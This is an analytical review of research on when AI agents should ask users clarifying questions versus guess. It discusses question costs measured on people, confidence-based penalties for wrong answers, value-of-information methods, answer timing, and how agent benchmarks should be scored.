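Ignoring any penalty for asking, asking is never worse than guessing, because the agent can still take the same action whatever the person answers. It is strictly better unless one action is best for every goal the agent considers possible. Suppose the manager who wants a count of quick pit stops has a cutoff of 25 seconds in mind with probability 0.6 and 22 seconds with probability 0.4. If a correct count is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing 25 seconds is worth 0.6 on average, and asking is worth 1 minus the penalty. The agent asks because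 it shares the manager's reward and is uncertain about the goal, so nobody has to reward the question separately.

The argument fails if asking carries an artificial penalty, because the agent's reward then differs from the person's. It also fails if the agent is wrongly certain of the goal. Even when the assumptions hold, the argument only describes what the best possible agent would do. Li and colleagues' model still rarely asked when it was rewarded only for its final answer.

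### Users who always know the answer

Simulated users fit the assumptions of an assistance game better than people do. They have a definite goal, reply at once, tell the truth and never lose patience. A manager who asks for quick pit stops may not have a number in mind. The agent's question would then make the manager choose one, which could be very useful, but a reward based on a fixed goal can't measure that benefit. The manager might also misremember the firm's definition, and an agent trained only with reliable users would have no reason to check the reply against other evidence.

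Deng et al. and Li et al. both acknowledge that they haven't tested their methods with the noisy or incomplete replies that real people give. Developers could train agents with several kinds of simulated user, including some who misunderstand the question, change their minds or say they don't know. This would teach an agent to cope with such replies, but not how often real people give them.

Some limit on questions would make sense even if the user never tired of answering, because asking more can stop helping. When Deng and colleagues allowed more questions per task, the average success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distract the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that success stopped rising as the number of questions grew, while the user could answer a smaller share of them.

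Few studies have tested these methods with real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant, and those who worked with CollabLLM were more satisfied and spent less time. It is encouraging that the benefits carried over to people, because the model had learned from simulated users. But a person writing a document can see most of the assistant's wrong guesses on the page, so the study can't show whether the same training would prevent an agent from making a mistake that the user doesn't notice.

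The evidence that frontier developers use such methods is mostly indirect. Most of Berant's co-authors worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind, Acikgoz's worked at Amazon Alexa, and researchers at Microsoft helped develop CollabLLM. That shows interest, but a company can publish a method without using it in a product. A reward for useful questions might also explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4 on HiL-Bench, but so might general improvements in the model's ability to explore a task.

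The methods may also work differently on frontier models. Li and colleagues tested theirs only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 already asked plenty of questions about software, but most were irrelevant, so a reward for better questions would probably help an agent like it more than a bonus for asking.

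## Scoring that charges a question what it costs the user

If a benchmark answered every question truthfully and subtracted nothing for asking, an agent could ask about facts it could look up, or choices the user could easily change later, without lowering its score. That would distort the score as badly as giving no benefit for asking. To reward the right amount of asking, a score has to subtract c, the actual burden each question puts on the user. Berant and colleagues showed that a model can learn to ask less as a stated penalty rises, but they chose the penalties for the experiment and didn't measure how much a question burdens anyone.

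### How much of the user's time a question takes

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, timed people answering a robot's questions. The robot has to find one particular object after a vague request, such as "Find the cabinet" in a building with several cabinets. With an earlier method, the robot asks open questions, for example about the cabinet's colour and material. With the method in *ProCompNav*, it first collects several candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions that divide them, such as whether there is a TV on top.

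Twenty people answered yes-or-no and open questions about objects pictured on their screens. The median answer took 2.69 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open ones, and all 20 people preferred the yes-or-no questions. Open questions took longer even though 89% of the answers to them contained at most three Korean words. The language model that played the user in the main tests wrote much more, about 110 tokens per search in reply to open questions. The length of a simulated user's replies is therefore a poor guide to the burden on real people.

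Counting questions can also give a wrong picture of how much of the user's time they take. In one set of tests, the open method asked an average of 1.2 questions per search and the yes-or-no method asked 2.2. At the median times above, users would spend about 11 seconds answering with the open method and 6 with the yes-or-no method. A flat penalty per question would therefore penalise the open method less, even though it takes more of the user's time.

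Quick questions can carry a different risk, because one wrong click can eliminate the right cabinet. When Kwon and colleagues reversed 20% of the simulated user's yes-or-no answers, the share of successful searches fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. Similar errors in replies to open questions made little difference, but the open method succeeded in only about 11% of searches with or without them.

A separate study, also with 20 people, compared two ways of delivering three yes-or-no questions. In one session the questions came together after nearly three minutes, and in the other they came about a minute apart. Participants could do other work while they waited, and a sound told them when the robot had a question. Fourteen preferred to get the questions together. The median answer took 5.28 seconds in that session and 6.27 seconds in the other, about twice as long as in the first study. Participants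 may have needed time to switch from their other work, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

These times are probably close to a minimum. Participants could see the object, whereas a manager might have to look up the firm's definition of a quick pit stop. The timing also stopped when they submitted an answer, so it left out any time spent getting back to other work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites 2008 research by Mark and colleagues that measured this recovery time, and earlier work by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes.

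To turn seconds into a penalty, a developer has to compare them with the value of the task. Suppose a successful result is worth an hour of the user's time. The penalty for a question that takes nine seconds to answer is about 0.003 of a success, or about 0.09 if answering also disrupts five minutes of other work. If the task would save the user only a minute, the penalty for the nine seconds alone is 0.15. The preference for batched questions suggests splitting the penalty into one part for each interruption and a smaller part for the effort of each answer. An agent that put three questions in one message would then receive only one interruption penalty.

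### A penalty that sets the confidence needed to answer

Pricing questions correctly won't make an agent careful if its score treats a harmful result like an unfinished one. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on how sure the model should be before it answers. Call the required confidence t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it can expect

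p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score will answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, as in the opening example. A guess with p = 0.6 is again worth −0.6, so the model does better to say "I don't know". With t = 0, there is no penalty, and any guess that might be right has a better expected score than "I don't know", as under ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.

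The grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by awarding t points for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, the model would earn 0.6 points on average by guessing and a certain 0.75 by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they thought it was easier to understand.

### Telling the model the penalty in advance

If the grader doesn't state the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to it. Bold models will do best when the penalty is small and cautious ones when it is large, so the ranking depends partly on whether a model's habits happen to suit the grader. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule alongside the question, as exams usually do for students.

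They tested this with four models on the factual questions of SimpleQA, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score per question was 0.05 without the rule in the prompt and 0.18 with it, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

Having a model answer twice and abstain when its answers disagree makes it more cautious but lowers its accuracy, which would have led a developer to reject the method. An open rubric also removed this conflict. When the rubric set no penalty, the models used their two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly for all four. When it set a penalty, they abstained when their answers disagreed and again scored higher than without the method.

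But the models still judged their own chances poorly when they were told the penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero when they answered only once, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. An agent with the same weakness could know the exact penalty for asking the user a question and still guess too often, because it overestimated p.

Real users also rarely state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use, and that they could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. A benchmark for agents would need tasks both with and without a stated rubric.

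### Adding someone who can answer

These rubrics have three categories: correct, incorrect and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that the categories leave out other responses to uncertainty, including asking questions. To score questions properly, a benchmark has to include someone who can answer them and a penalty for asking.

With t = 0.75 and the chances of success from the opening example, the agent can expect:

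| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guesses (p = 0.6) | −0.60 |
| Stops and says it can't finish | 0 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer (s = 0.95) | 0.80 − c |
| Asks and then stops, when nobody answers | −c |

Asking is best here if c is below 0.80. In the opening example, the limit was 1.4 with the same penalty, because the agent could only ask or guess, and guessing was worth −0.60. Here the agent can also stop and score 0, so asking has to be worth more than 0. If the agent's guess had a 0.9 chance of success, guessing would be worth 0.60, and asking would be best only if c were below 0.20.

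An open rubric for agents could state that a wrong result loses three points, an unfinished task scores zero and each interruption loses 0.05 points. It should also describe what the user knows, because an agent can't estimate s without knowing whether it is questioning the programmer who wrote the code or a customer who has only seen an error message.

### The price hidden in each score

Benchmarks that don't state a penalty for asking a question still have an implicit one. The table shows when asking one more question raises an agent's score under the rules described so far.

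| Score | When one more question raises it |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, nobody answers | Never |
| Pass rate, somebody answers | When it improves the chance of passing at all |
| Ask-F1 | When its chance of filling a gap is more than half the current score |
| Gain per question | When it adds more than the average question so far |
| Value of the result minus the cost of questions | When it adds more than the stated price |

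The rule for Ask-F1 follows from its definition. If each relevant question fills one gap, then for a single task

Ask-F1 = 2 × gaps filled / (questions asked + gaps in the task).

An agent that has filled three of four gaps with three questions has an Ask-F1 of 86%. If its best remaining question has a 40% chance of filling the last gap, asking it would lower the agent's expected score to 85%. An agent that maximised Ask-F1 would therefore stop, even though it can't pass the task without the last answer. An agent that has filled only one of the four gaps with ten questions has an Ask-F1 of 14%, so it gains from any question with more than a 7% chance of filling another gap. Ask-F1 therefore discourages further questions most in agents that have asked well so far. It also can't reward an agent for asking nothing when a task has no gaps, because recall is then undefined.

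Scoring agents by gain per question favours those that ask only their most valuable question. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on this measure with the busy executive than with the waiting user. But the waiting user's answers added 8.9 more points of progress per run than the executive's, for about 0.47 more questions. Asking more was therefore better unless the burden of each extra question on the user outweighed about 19 points of progress.

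Only the last rule in the table can give the agent the same goal as the user. For that, the penalty for asking a question must match the burden on the user, and the score must also account for the harm from wrong results.

### Estimating what a question is worth

An agent that knows the price still has to estimate what an answer would add. Dong and colleagues built a method for this that works while the agent is running and needs no extra training. It follows these steps:

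1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each available action, the method averages the value of the result across those possibilities. The highest average is the value of acting now.
3. The method considers a small set of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, the model predicts how likely each reply is. It then imagines receiving that reply, revises its probabilities and finds the value of the best action.
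5. The method averages these values over the possible replies, then subtracts the value of acting now and the price of the question.
6. If any question has a positive result, the agent asks the best one and repeats the process with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the agent with the pit-stop request thinks the cutoff is 25 seconds with probability 0.60, 22 seconds with probability 0.25 and 20 seconds with probability 0.15. Acting now has an expected value of 0.60. If the agent asks whether the cutoff is 25 seconds, the answer will be yes 60% of the time, and the count will then be right. Otherwise, 22 seconds becomes the best guess, with probability 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. The expected value after asking is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.85, so the question adds 0.25 before subtracting the penalty for asking. Asking whether the cutoff is 20 seconds adds only 0.15. A multiple-choice question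 with all three cutoffs adds 0.40, so it is the best of the three questions if they all carry the same penalty.

Dong and colleagues, who published the method at a 2026 conference on computational linguistics, tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping with vague requests. They compared it with never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's reported confidence reached a set level, and prompting the model to ask when unsure. Prompting was inconsistent and did worse than the more structured methods.

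One set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash combined two tasks, guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease. The table shows the scores after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

| Price per question | Best alternative | Score of best alternative | Score of value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
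| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best one for each question penalty. A developer wouldn't normally know the best setting in advance, and it changed as the penalty rose. Without this tuning, the new method did better at the three lowest penalties but worse at the two highest. Its largest lead, 1.36 points, came at the middle penalty, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result for high penalties.

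With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the agent would have scored higher if it had never asked. An agent using this method asks only when it expects a net gain, so if its probabilities are accurate, its expected score should be at least as high as if it never asked. The lower score suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, which may be part of the reason.

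The method did respond to the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. In an example with the same penalty for each question in both tasks, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the confidence rule would have stopped.

Someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each result, although Dong and colleagues call the method free of parameters. They assumed the same penalty for every question and didn't measure the burden on people. They also supplied a fixed set of possible actions and questions, which a real programming task doesn't have. The method evaluates only one question ahead, so it could fail on a task with four critical gaps, where the first answer alone is worth almost nothing.

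### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer can also fall as the agent works. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures this on 84 incomplete tasks from the collection by Pu and colleagues. The researchers removed the agent's tool for asking and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." They sent it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model needed with full instructions.

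They expected an answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on it. By their formula, an answer is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of work not yet committed. An answer worth 0.35 at the start would be worth at most 0.14 once 60% of the work depended on a guess. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo this work.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. It is unclear what the agent should produce when the goal is missing, and which data it should use when an input is missing.

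| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

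On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal restored almost all of the lost performance, but an answer halfway through helped very little. On the software tasks, even very late answers helped, perhaps because an agent can usually rewrite code it has just written. Some of these differences are noise, since the groups were small and agents sometimes did better with an early answer than with full instructions from the start.

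According to the paper's summary, an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. The detailed results mostly don't support this. The researchers report 22 average success rates for answers at 70% or 90%, across different benchmarks and kinds of information. Six were lower than the rate with no answer, four were the same and 12 were higher.

Late answers can still waste work. On TheAgentCompany, when an answer came 90% of the way through a run, 22% of the agent's earlier actions didn't appear in runs with full instructions. The figure was zero when the answer came 10% of the way through. Some of those extra actions may have been useful exploration, so the real waste was probably smaller. A score based only on success wouldn't count this delay to the user.

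In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that the models asked about goals too late. But in their tests on TheAgentCompany, the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference, so this conclusion depends on results from other tasks.

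Asking at the very start is also a problem, because Claude found few of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks without exploring first. A sensible agent would therefore explore without changing anything, then settle the goal before doing work that depends on it. It could ask about particular data later. Batching questions spares the user some interruptions, but delaying a question about the goal can do more harm than interrupting would.

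### Developers' rules on when to ask

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the guideline in the February 2025 version as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

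Stating an assumption protects users only if they read it in time to correct a mistake. To give credit for stated assumptions, a benchmark could let the simulated user read them and ask for a correction, and deduct points for the time this takes the user.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec also covers agents given incomplete instructions. OpenAI expects them to fill in details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects", which fits the ask-or-guess rule.

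These norms point in a sensible direction, but they don't quantify the burden a question puts on the user. Two graders could both accept that an agent should ask "when appropriate" and still disagree about whether it should have asked what "quick" meant. OpenAI's guidance on errors has the same limitation. Kalai and colleagues point out that it ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Under that ranking alone, a developer could justify a confidence target of 0.1 or 0.9.

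### What a benchmark would have to report

A net score calculated with a single penalty for asking can't show that an agent asks the right amount. The table gives the average value to the user at four different penalties per question, using the hypothetical agents from the discussion of complete tasks. In that example, 30% of requests have gaps, and agents succeed 60% of the time when they guess and 95% of the time when they have full information. Agents can ask at most one question per task.

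| Agent | Free | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Always asks | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| Asks about every gap and in 5% of complete tasks | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.883 | 0.816 |
| Asks only when the answer is worth the price | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.845 |

The third agent is close to the best possible when the penalty per question is 0.05. At 0.40, it would serve the user better by never asking, because an answer adds only 0.35. A benchmark should therefore report net scores at several penalties, next to those of simple policies such as never asking and always asking the same number of questions. If a simple policy does clearly better at some penalty, the agent is asking too many or too few questions at that penalty, or the wrong ones.

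To tell these faults apart, the researchers have to run the same agent with no answers, with answers to its own questions, and with every missing fact supplied. They also need to examine the questions the agent didn't ask, which they could do by supplying one unrequested fact at a time, rerunning the task, and checking whether the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. If a task requires several answers together, they would have to supply facts in groups. To find needless questions, they could include tasks with no missing information and tasks where the missing information doesn't matter.

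The penalty for asking a question should be based on data from people. Researchers could time users like those the agent will serve as they answer a sample of its questions, including any time spent searching for the answer and getting back to work. The researchers should report interruptions separately from questions, and count the harm from wrong results separately from unfinished tasks. Some prompts should state the penalties for questions and failures, and others should leave the agent to infer them from an ordinary description of the user and the task.

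The mix of tasks should also resemble real requests. If only 5% of requests in the example above had a gap, the agent that never asks would score 0.933, and the third agent, with a question penalty of 0.20, would score 0.931. With gaps in 30% of requests and the same penalty, the third agent leads by nearly four points. A developer can't choose between the two agents without knowing how often its own users leave something out.
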